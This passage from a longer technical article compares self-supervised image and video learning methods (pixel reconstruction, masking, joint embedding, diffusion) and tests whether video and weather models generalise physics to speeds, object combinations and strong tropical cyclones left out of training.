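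The 45% accuracy is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so "uninformative" is too strong a word for the top directions. The classifier learned from labels, so the experiment measures what the filtered pixels contain, not what an autoencoder learns from them. It still shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to what is useful for recognizing objects. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was worse for pictures with backgrounds, higher resolutions and tasks with more classes. For pictures without backgrounds, the two relied on much the same directions.

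Balestriero and LeCun also tracked several autoencoders during training. All learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones much later. This may be why masked autoencoders keep improving at classification even after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, long after their reconstructions look good.

In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ten kinds of objects. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture, but one also received the class labels during training. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The labels gave one network extra information, so we can't conclude that reconstruction alone would ever produce the better code. But we can't tell from the reconstruction error which of the two codes a network has, just as we couldn't tell from two identical pictures of a skull how differently Kumar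 and colleagues' networks had drawn them.

### What masking changes

An autoencoder can learn different features if it has to repair a damaged input, depending on the kind of damage. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to both numbers in the example. If the code keeps a feature of variance $\lambda$, the best linear reconstruction reduces the error by

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2}$$

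With $\sigma^2=4$, the reduction is 6.2 for the background and 0.2 for the cue. The reduction always grows with $\lambda$, so no amount of noise makes the cue the better choice. Balestriero and LeCun prove that in a linear model, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does not change how well the learned features work for any classification task.

Masking can change which feature an autoencoder should keep. In a picture of five pixels, suppose one flickers independently with a variance of 9, while the other four always share a single value with a variance of 1, so together they contribute 4. An ordinary autoencoder with room for one number keeps the flickering pixel, because that removes 9 from the error instead of 4. A masked autoencoder's loss covers only the hidden pixels. Keeping the flickering pixel doesn't reduce this loss, because the pixel doesn't help predict the others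 when it is visible and can't be predicted from them when it is hidden. Any visible pixel among the other four gives the value of the hidden ones, so the code should keep their shared value.

Masking rewards features that extend across the picture, even if they don't help to recognize anything, so it may favor the sky as much as an animal. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking helped classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where the features useful for reconstruction were already useful for classification, it hurt classification unless the hidden patches were single pixels. By their account, masking raised the masked autoencoder's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from about 50% to 74%.

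### When latent prediction needs less help

A latent predictor can still represent the background, even though it doesn't have to reproduce it. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out when joint embedding and reconstruction each discard irrelevant features. Joint embedding is a form of latent prediction in which the encoder has to give two altered versions of an image the same representation. Representations must also vary between different images, which prevents collapse.

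Their proofs concern linear models with unlimited data, and they are easiest to follow in the example with cats and dogs. Suppose the alterations add noise with a variance of 1 to the cue. To the background they add noise with $\alpha^2$ times the variance that the background already has. By the formula for noisy inputs, an autoencoder with room for one number gains 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 from the cue and

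$$\frac{9^2}{9+9\alpha^2}=\frac{9}{1+\alpha^2}$$

from the background, so it keeps the cue only if $\alpha^2$ is above 17. Joint embedding instead keeps whatever is most stable between the two versions. The share of a feature's variance that doesn't come from the alterations is 0.5 for the cue and

$$\frac{9}{9+9\alpha^2}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}$$

for the background. The background's original variance cancels out, and joint embedding keeps the cue once $\alpha^2$ is above 1.

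| Variance of the background | Reconstruction keeps the cue if | Joint embedding keeps the cue if |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $\alpha^2>17$ | $\alpha^2>1$ |
| 0.25 | always | $\alpha^2>1$ |

With a faint background, reconstruction is the safer method, because the cue is already the larger feature. Van Assel and colleagues prove more generally that reconstruction can work with less suitable alterations than joint embedding if the variance of every irrelevant feature is below a certain threshold, and that the reverse is true if every variance is above it. In this example, the threshold is the variance of the cue. If some irrelevant features have variances above the threshold and others below it, the result doesn't establish which method is better.

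There is also a proof that more data can't compensate for unsuitable alterations with either method. A classifier trained on labels doesn't have this problem, because the same label appears with many backgrounds, so the classifier can learn to ignore them.

To test the theory on deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues damaged ImageNet photographs by pixelating them, adding noise or blurring them. Between the mildest and most severe damage, a masked autoencoder lost an average of 25.1% of its classification accuracy, while two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, lost 10.5% and 12.4%. These results agree with the theory, but the objective may not account for the whole difference, because the methods also alter their training images differently and BYOL used a different architecture.

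Van Assel and colleagues recommend joint embedding for most real data, where irrelevant features tend to be large. This supports LeCun's advice to predict representations instead of inputs. But joint embedding depends on someone choosing alterations that change the irrelevant features and leave the useful ones mostly intact, which requires some idea of what the model will be used for.

### Pixio and its two billion images

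In December 2025, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Pixio, a masked autoencoder from researchers mainly at Meta. Its features often match or beat those of DINOv3, a leading latent-prediction model also from Meta. Pixio keeps the original method of hiding most of an image and predicting its pixels, with four changes.

**A deeper decoder.** The best features in the original encoder came from about the 20th of its 32 layers. Yang and colleagues suspect that the small decoder couldn't reconstruct the pixels by itself, so the later encoder layers were doing part of the reconstruction. They increased the decoder from 8 layers to 32.

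**Larger hidden blocks.** A model can often fill in one missing patch by copying its neighbours. Pixio hides blocks of 4 × 4 patches, each block 64 pixels wide, so the model has to use more distant parts of the picture. Blocks twice as wide worked poorly because their contents were too hard to predict.

**More class tokens.** Besides a vector for each patch, the encoder has an extra vector, called a class token, that can collect information about the whole picture. Pixio has eight class tokens instead of one, because a single vector may not have room for the type of scene, the objects, the style and the camera angle.

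Pixio learned from 2 billion images collected from the web, a more varied set than the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs used to train the original model. Yang and colleagues used an earlier model to measure how hard each image was to reconstruct, and sampled the harder ones more often. They also filtered out many images that consisted mostly of text.

They tested the first three changes by classifying each ImageNet picture according to the labels of the pictures with the most similar features. Deepening the decoder to 32 layers raised accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%. Hiding blocks of 2 × 2 patches instead of single patches raised it by 19 points when the decoder was still small, and using four class tokens instead of one raised it from 63.3% to 75.1%. More data did not make up for leaving out these changes. When they trained both designs on the same 2 billion images, the original reached 37.9%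 and a version with all three changes reached 59.5%.

Larger blocks probably help because the network can no longer get the target from an easy local source, which is also why hiding the intermediate states helped in Detkov and Thomson's experiments.

Yang and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small network, either linear or with several layers, to predict the depth at each pixel from the encoder's features. The table gives the root-mean-square error in metres, so lower is better. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes, and KITTI contains street scenes recorded from a car.

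| | Parameters | NYUv2, several layers | NYUv2, linear | KITTI, several layers | KITTI, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original masked autoencoder | 631 million | 0.465 | 0.595 | 2.740 | 4.419 |
| DINOv3 | 841 million | 0.320 | 0.559 | 2.386 | 4.944 |
| Pixio | 631 million | 0.268 | 0.366 | 2.210 | 3.494 |

Pixio has the lowest error in every column. Its advantage is largest indoors with the linear network, which suggests that its features represent depth in an especially simple form. Even the original masked autoencoder beats DINOv3 on street scenes with the linear network.

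The results were more mixed when the researchers trained the whole model on synthetic scenes and tested it on other datasets. Pixio still had the lowest relative error on NYUv2, but on KITTI its error was 0.083, compared with 0.081 for DINOv3 and 0.074 for the older DINOv2. Yang and colleagues point out that DINOv2's training data included over a million street scenes. On Sintel, an animated film, Pixio's error was 0.535 and DINOv3's was 0.393. DINOv3 also did slightly better on DA-2K, which tests whether a model can tell which of two points is closer. It got 97.5% correct, and Pixio got 97.3%.

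The researchers trained this Pixio model to match the features of a larger model rather than predict pixels, which makes its objective latent. They had trained the larger model, which has 5.4 billion parameters, only to predict pixels. It did even better on indoor depth, with an error of 0.238, so the latent objective probably doesn't explain the smaller model's success. The DINOv3 model in the comparison had also learned from a larger one.

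### Whether depth answers the objection about recognition

Balestriero and LeCun objected that reconstruction gives low priority to the features needed to recognize objects. Good depth estimates don't directly answer this objection, because a method that favours features with a large effect on pixels should learn depth well. To predict a hidden block, a model has to continue surfaces, shadows and lines of perspective, which all depend on the shape of the scene. Telling apart two breeds of dog, by contrast, may depend on a few small details.

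Segmentation is more relevant because the model has to label every pixel with a category such as "bed" or "car". On ADE20K, a standard collection of everyday scenes, a score of 100 means that all predicted regions match the true ones. Pixio scored 53.6 with the larger network and 50.2 with a linear one. DINOv3 scored 52.3 and 50.3, and the original masked autoencoder scored 37.6 and 35.2. Pixio's features must therefore contain a lot of information about kinds of objects, and a linear network can extract it.

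Pixio classifies whole ImageNet images less accurately than DINOv3 when the encoder is frozen. The gap narrows substantially when researchers also retrain the encoder's last layer. This suggests that Pixio encodes much of the relevant information, but not in a form that a linear classifier can use directly.

The training data may account for part of the gap. ImageNet pictures made up about 10% of DINOv3's training data, while Yang and colleagues deliberately added none to theirs. When they trained one design on ImageNet, it reached 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an indoor depth error of 0.395. When they trained the same design on their 2 billion images, its accuracy was lower, at 59.5%, but so was its depth error, at 0.321. A model evidently learns more about objects from photographs that mostly show a single object, even when the loss measures only pixel error.

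Pixio therefore shows that pixel reconstruction can produce competitive features, but it doesn't refute the variance argument. It uses larger blocks and a deeper decoder because plain reconstruction used the encoder's capacity for the wrong things.

### Swapping summaries between two pictures

The follow-up *Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, September 2026) borrows from joint embedding but keeps the pixel loss. The method makes two altered versions of each image, hides different parts of each and encodes them separately. It then swaps their class tokens before decoding, so the decoder has to complete each version using a summary of the other. If the alterations change the brightness of each version independently, a summary helps the decoder by recording what the versions still share, such as a cat, rather than brightness.

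A variant that swaps the tokens only half the time classified ImageNet pictures by feature similarity 4.2 points more accurately than a masked autoencoder tuned with equal care. Its accuracy with a linear classifier was slightly lower, at 63.9% compared with 65.0%. The independent alterations were essential. When both versions received the same alterations and differed only in what was hidden, accuracy by feature similarity fell from 50.3% to 12.1%.

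Fuller and colleagues also tested the features on screenshots from three simple video games, although the encoder had learned only from photographs. They measured how well a probe could recover facts such as the height of a character or the position of an obstacle. Always swapping the tokens reduced the error by 64% on average over all training settings. With each method at its best setting, the error fell by 29%, 61% and 27% in the three games.

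Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still do worse than SimDINOv2, a recent latent-prediction model. But SimDINOv2 had the larger error in all three games. As with depth, predicting pixels seems to help most when a task depends on exactly where things are.

### Depth inside an image generator

Balestriero and LeCun proved that Gaussian noise doesn't help a linear autoencoder learn useful features. Diffusion models learn by removing Gaussian noise, but the proof doesn't settle what they learn, because they are nonlinear and aren't restricted to a low-dimensional code.

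In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for representations of depth inside the first version of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from captions. The model removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Its training included no explicit depth data. They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 denoising steps, and discarded those that were offensive, distorted or flat, such as comics. Since generated scenes have no true depth, they used other models to label the depth of each of the remaining 617 images and to mark its main object.

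They then trained linear probes on the activations of the attention layers. To score the outline of the main object, they used the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $A$ is the predicted region and $B$ is the labelled region, and a perfect match scores 1. The probes scored 0.85 at the last step, compared with at most 0.30 on a network with random parameters. Their depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the random network.

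A probe might do well only because the compressed image already contains the information, so Chen and colleagues also probed the network that compresses and decodes the images.

| | Main object, step 5 | Main object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Compression network | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

By step 5, the denoising network had nearly determined the layout, although the image still looked like noise to a person. The model that supplied the depth labels couldn't detect a hotel room's layout in the partly denoised images until step 11.

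Chen and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by shifting the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. They changed the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the new outline, then let the model finish the picture with the same caption and starting noise. The object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. A similar intervention on depth reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.63.

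This is good evidence that the network represents where things are in the picture and uses that information. The evidence that it uses depth is weaker, because shifting a depth map sideways also shifts every outline in it, and a network that represented only flat shapes might respond the same way. In a more specific test, the researchers inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it further back. In some pictures the new object became blurred, as distant things do in photographs. But they had to edit these maps by hand and made only a few. They had also shrunk the more distant objects in the maps, so the smaller objects in the results don't show that the network represents perspective.

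### New images from old patches

A diffusion model can also produce convincing new pictures without representing whole objects. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a denoiser with the lowest possible loss on its training images could never generate anything new. Given a noisy image $y$, its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

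$$\hat x=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Suppose the training set has only two pictures of nine pixels each, one all black (−1) and one all white (1), and that $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$. If the noisy pixels average 0.1, slightly closer to white than to black, the white picture gets 98% of the weight. The next step moves the image towards white, which increases that weight further, and the process ends with an exact copy of the white picture.

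Such a denoiser has the lowest loss on the training set but not on the training distribution, because it would do badly on new pictures from the same source. Real diffusion models do generate new pictures, so something keeps them from reaching the lowest training loss. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two properties of convolutional networks, an older design for image models. Each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, and the network does the same calculation everywhere in the picture.

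With these restrictions, the best denoiser applies the formula to each neighbourhood separately. It moves every pixel towards the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Distant pixels can follow patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic of patches. With the black and white training pictures and neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, the only rule is that each pixel must have the majority colour of its neighbourhood. A picture that is black on the left and white on the right satisfies this rule, because each pixel at the border has the same colour as six of the nine pixels in its neighbourhood, counting itself. A white line one pixel wide on black breaks it. The denoiser can therefore produce a huge number of new pictures from two training pictures.

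The theory predicts the individual pictures that trained networks produce. Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the neighbourhood at each denoising step in trained networks, then gave their formula and the networks the same starting noise. On small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects, the median $r^2$ between the two results ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so the network can start a leg in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there already are.

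A convincing new picture from one of these networks is no evidence that the network represents trousers. But most modern image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For a network with attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a denoiser that only copies training images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. Kamb and Ganguli don't have a full theory of how attention does this.

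Chen and colleagues found a similar division in Stable Diffusion, where the convolutional layers represented depth less clearly than the attention layers. Networks with and without attention can be trained with the same loss, so what a denoiser learns about a scene seems to depend heavily on whether its architecture can combine information from across the image.

### Classifying with a generative model

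Having to model every pixel can also be an advantage. A classifier trained on labels can take a shortcut. If nearly all cows in its training pictures stand on grass and nearly all camels on sand, it can get most of them right from the ground alone, and then it has little reason to learn what a cow looks like. A generative classifier instead learns what the pictures in each class look like and chooses the class that makes a new picture most probable:

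$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Suppose that 5% of cows and 95% of camels stand on sand, and that the animal's visible shape has a probability of 0.9 for a cow and 0.001 for a camel. If ground and shape are independent within each class and the classes are equally common, a cow on sand scores 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 as a cow and 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 as a camel, so the generative classifier labels it correctly despite the misleading ground. By Bayes' rule, an ordinary classifier with perfect probabilities would give the same answer. But the two learn different things from limited data, because the generative model has to account for the animal's shape even where the ground would be enough to guess the label.

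*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests this idea with diffusion models for images and next-token predictors for text. Generative classifiers consistently did better than ordinary ones on standard benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data. Unlike some other remedies, they didn't require researchers to identify the shortcuts in advance.

This is compatible with the variance argument because the two apply to different situations. Modelling the whole picture can crowd out a small cue when a code has little room, but with enough capacity it keeps the model from ignoring that cue just because something else already predicts the label. The baselines also differ. Van Assel and colleagues compared reconstruction with joint embedding, which uses alterations to discard what is irrelevant, while a generative classifier is compared with a network that discards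 whatever its training labels don't require.

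## Predicting video and weather under conditions left out of training

The path of a ball and the forces in a storm follow known laws, whereas no formula says what a cow on sand should look like. Researchers can therefore work out the right answer for balls and storms even in cases they have kept out of the training data, such as a range of speeds or every storm above a certain strength. A network that has learned the law should predict these cases about as well as familiar ones. As with the orbit model, high accuracy on familiar cases doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on the withheld ones.

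### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) simulated three kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling in a curve. They trained diffusion models from scratch to continue each video from its first three frames, which are enough to determine the balls' speed.

The balls in the training videos had a radius of 0.7 to 1.5 units and a speed of 1 to 4 units per second. The tests added radii from 0.3 to 2.0 and speeds from 0 to 6. To score a generated video, the researchers located each ball in every frame, calculated its velocity from the change in position, and averaged the error:

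$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of frames in which they are fully visible, $v$ is the measured velocity and $\hat v$ the true one.

For a single ball moving at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters had an error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range. This is nearly perfect, since the measuring method gives 0.010 even on the true videos. Outside the range, the network's error was 0.427, although the ball still moved at constant velocity. A larger network did no better outside the range, and more data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized network trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos had out-of-range errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358. The training loss didn't measure predictions outside the range, so those predictions depended on inductive bias, as they did with broken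 prompts in the artificial languages.

Kang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The networks work on a compressed version of each video, but compressing and restoring the true videos hardly changed the measured velocities. In the collision task, adding the initial state as numbers slightly increased the error outside the range. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which had already been trained on a large collection of internet videos. Its error was 0.051 within the range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a medium-sized network trained from scratch. Since it did badly even within the range, fine-tuning may have adapted it poorly to such plain videos, so the result is weak evidence about what it had learned from realistic ones.

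### New combinations of familiar objects

The networks were much better at combining things they had learned separately. In another simulated world, each video showed a red ball and four other objects falling and colliding. The four objects were of different kinds, chosen from eight kinds such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues left ten of these combinations out of training and asked ten people whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

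| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that developers should add more varied combinations, not just more videos. That may be right, but this experiment increased both at once. The human raters also judged by first impression, so they could have missed small errors in speed.

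Models also tend to predict a new case better when familiar cases surround it. When the researchers left out a block of speeds from the middle of the range for two colliding balls, the error on those speeds was close to the error on familiar ones, but it was large for speeds outside the training range. A wide gap in the middle could still cause errors. Networks trained on single balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 tended to slow down or speed up a ball whose speed fell in between, until it resembled the training videos. Networks trained with a narrower gap mostly kept the right speed.

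### Signs of copying

Kang and colleagues attribute these errors to the network imitating the closest training case. To test this, they trained one network on videos of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images, in which the balls move left. They showed both networks slower balls moving right. In the first network's predictions the balls moved too fast, and in the second's they sometimes turned around and moved left.

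A ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the network is imitating the closest training case, closeness must depend on something other than velocity, perhaps the overall look of the first frames. A slow ball moves only 0.2 units across those three frames, much less than its own width, so its direction barely changes how they look.

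In another test, all the training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. When the researchers started a video with a blue ball, the network turned it into a square straight after the given frames, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Similar tests with other pairs of properties showed that the network was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

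The training videos fit two rules, "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are round", much as the sentences about walruses fitted two rules for forming questions. Most people would choose the first rule, but the network followed the second. This makes some sense, because colour affects more pixels than shape does. A ball covers 79% of a square of the same width, so changing one into the other alters only the corners, while changing an object's colour alters every pixel of it. How much a property affects the pixels also determines what an autoencoder learns first.

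However, the network can also produce combinations of motion that were absent from its training videos. After training on videos in which either a red ball or a blue square moved while the other stayed still, it could correctly show both moving at once. It seems to reuse pieces of what it has learned, somewhat as convolutional diffusion models build new pictures from patches of their training images.

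### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them events that can't happen, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and vanishing, and measuring whether they look for longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, apply the same idea to video models. LeCun is one of the authors, and their main subject is V-JEPA, a latent predictor that learned from ordinary videos with parts hidden. They measure its "surprise" as the difference between the future it predicts and the future that follows:

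$$S_t=\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_{\text{past}}))-\mathrm{Enc}(x_{\text{future}})\rVert_1$$

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The researchers average $S_t$ over each of two nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. The model gets the pair right if the impossible video has the higher average, and random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, two sets of simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, a set of real videos. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random parameters. So did two language models that can process video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the researchers tested them differently, by showing them a pair of videos and asking which was impossible.

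V-JEPA's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of event. The table compares the average accuracy of five smaller V-JEPA models with that of 20 untrained networks.

| What the impossible video violates | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish (IntPhys) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects without support fall (GRASP) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
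| Objects don't change direction by themselves (GRASP) | 62.0% | 54.3% |

On GRASP, V-JEPA had no significant advantage in detecting objects that changed colour, passed through each other or failed to move when hit. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the model's low frame rate. V-JEPA also failed the gravity and solidity tests on InfLevel-lab, but those require remembering an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time.

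### What else differs between the two video models

V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 learned from different videos, so these scores don't isolate the effect of predicting representations instead of pixels. When Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA only on short clips of people handling objects, it scored close to chance on IntPhys. When they trained it on 128 hours of tutorial videos, it scored above 70% on every property tested there. The difference in training videos might therefore explain some of V-JEPA's advantage over VideoMAEv2.

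The measure may also put pixel predictors at a disadvantage. Suppose a network has learned that a ball always comes out from behind a screen, but can't tell which of five equally likely pixels it will appear at. The ball has a value of 1 and the background 0. If the network was trained on squared error, it will predict the average, 0.2 at each pixel. If the ball appears at one of them, the surprise is 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6. If it never appears, the surprise is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The network gets this pair wrong even though it predicted the ball's return. A latent predictor can avoid the problem if its representation records that there is a ball but not exactly where. Training a probe on VideoMAEv2's activations could show whether it keeps track of hidden objects.

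For each model and property, the researchers also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score. When they used the same number throughout, scores dropped, though V-JEPA stayed above chance. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out pixel predictors learning intuitive physics.

Within V-JEPA, the prediction task made less difference. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points, and adding future-frame prediction to the training didn't help. This supports the claim that whether a model predicts pixels or latent representations matters more than which parts of the video are hidden. A fair test of that claim would train a pixel predictor and a latent predictor on the same videos with the same parts hidden. Even that test wouldn't show whether a model can learn how objects interact from watching alone. Garrido and colleagues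 suggest that it may have to act on the objects, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, raises a similar doubt.

### Real experiments and commercial video generators

The companies behind the best-known video generators don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't tell which cases are new to a model. They can still compare a generated video with a real event. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), by Motamed and colleagues, introduces Physics-IQ, a collection of filmed experiments on mechanics, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. A model continues each film and is scored on how closely its version matches what happened. The paper concludes that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone, but significant challenges remain.

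Comparing a predicted video with a real film is a stricter test than checking it for visible mistakes. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it doesn't break, such as that solid objects don't pass through each other. A video of a ball falling with half the correct acceleration could get all five points, but the ball would soon be in a different place from the one in the real film.

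*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark, revised 57.6% of its samples, and ranked six video models on both versions. The two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, about 11 kept their order and four swapped. Small differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

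*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), by Wiedemer and colleagues, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 instructions for tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do, such as outlining objects or finding a path through a maze, and it solved many of them by generating a video of the solution. But Google's system includes a language model that rewrites the instructions before the video model receives them. The paper treats the two models as one system and acknowledges that the language model probably supplied the solution to some tasks. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with physics. A generated apple may fall because the model has learned how objects fall, or simply because the prompt mentions falling.

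The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that success with any one capable model is enough to show what video models can do, while Physics-IQ measures how closely a model's continuations match real events. A model could learn to solve many mazes and still generate video in which water drains from a glass at the wrong speed. Neither test withholds anything from training, so success on either could come from similar videos in the training set.

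### Cyclones removed from the training data

Weather models allow researchers to withhold real events. FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI weather models, receives 20 atmospheric quantities, such as wind and pressure, for points all over the globe and predicts their values six hours later:

$$x(t+\Delta t)=M(x(t),\theta)$$

where $x$ is the state of the atmosphere and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own prediction as the next input. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

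In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how AI weather models handle "gray swans", events that are physically possible but missing from the record. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so the team removed every training example with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This cut the data by a quarter and excluded roughly the cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other networks on all the data, or with a random quarter removed but every strong cyclone kept. They then tested all the networks on 20 later storms with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

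Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones, the storms strengthened at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken, much as the balls changed speed until they matched the training videos. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

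Average accuracy did not reveal the problem. All the networks were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones, which depend mostly on large-scale winds. Strong cyclones are so rare and small that errors in forecasting them have little effect on a global average. For the same reason, training a network to forecast them does little to reduce its training error.

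These networks' training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them and hadn't been removed. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. The two kinds of storm also have different wind patterns around the centre. The networks apparently couldn't apply what they had learned from storms outside the tropics to tropical cyclones.

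### Learning from storms in another ocean

Sun and colleagues also trained some networks without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific and others without those in the North Atlantic. Both kinds forecast Category 5 storms in the ocean whose strong cyclones had been left out much better than the networks trained without any strong cyclones, and the pressure in many of the forecast storms fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of a network trained on all the data.

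This surprised the researchers, because a network can infer from its inputs where on the globe each point lies. It could have learned separate rules for each ocean, just as Othello-GPT has neurons for moves to a single square. The result suggests that FourCastNet applies at least some of the same rules to cyclones in both places. In Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh says that a study of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 led to the same conclusion, that the models can forecast an event that a region has never had if similar events have occurred elsewhere.

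The networks had not learned an important physical relation, however. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds of a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $V$ is the speed of the wind around the centre, $r$ is the distance from the centre and $f$ describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Near the centre, the height rises steeply outwards, so air is pushed inwards, and the fast rotating wind balances that force. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this relation, but the forecast storms didn't within about 200 km of the centre. This was no less true of the networks trained on all the data, so it can't be the main reason why the others failed on strong cyclones.

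### Disturbing an average atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) found much more evidence of realistic physics in another model, Pangu-Weather. They added a local disturbance to the average atmosphere for the season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. Signals in the real atmosphere take time to travel, but nothing in the training enforces this, so they had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once.

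Pangu-Weather would normally turn the average state into something else, so they subtracted that change at every step:

$$x(t+1)=N(x(t))-\big(N(\bar x)-\bar x\big)+f$$

Here $N$ is one step of the model, $\bar x$ is the average state and $f$ is an optional source of heat. With no disturbance and no added heat, the atmosphere stays at $\bar x$, so any change must come from the disturbance.

They ran four tests:

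- **Heating the tropics** by 0.1 °C a day produced a pattern of winds near the heated area that meteorologists know from theory. Waves then spread gradually towards higher latitudes over 20 days.
- **A disturbance over the North Pacific** in winter grew into realistic storms with fronts, and smaller storms formed behind them in the cold air. In summer conditions, the storms were much weaker, as they should be.
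- **A patch of low pressure without any wind** first drew air inwards. Within six hours, the wind had turned clockwise until it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, which is what the Earth's rotation should do at that latitude. At the equator, the turning was slower.
- **Weak low-pressure areas over the tropical Atlantic** became hurricanes only if the initial drop in pressure was more than about 5 hPa. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a disturbance that had previously grown into a hurricane quickly died out.

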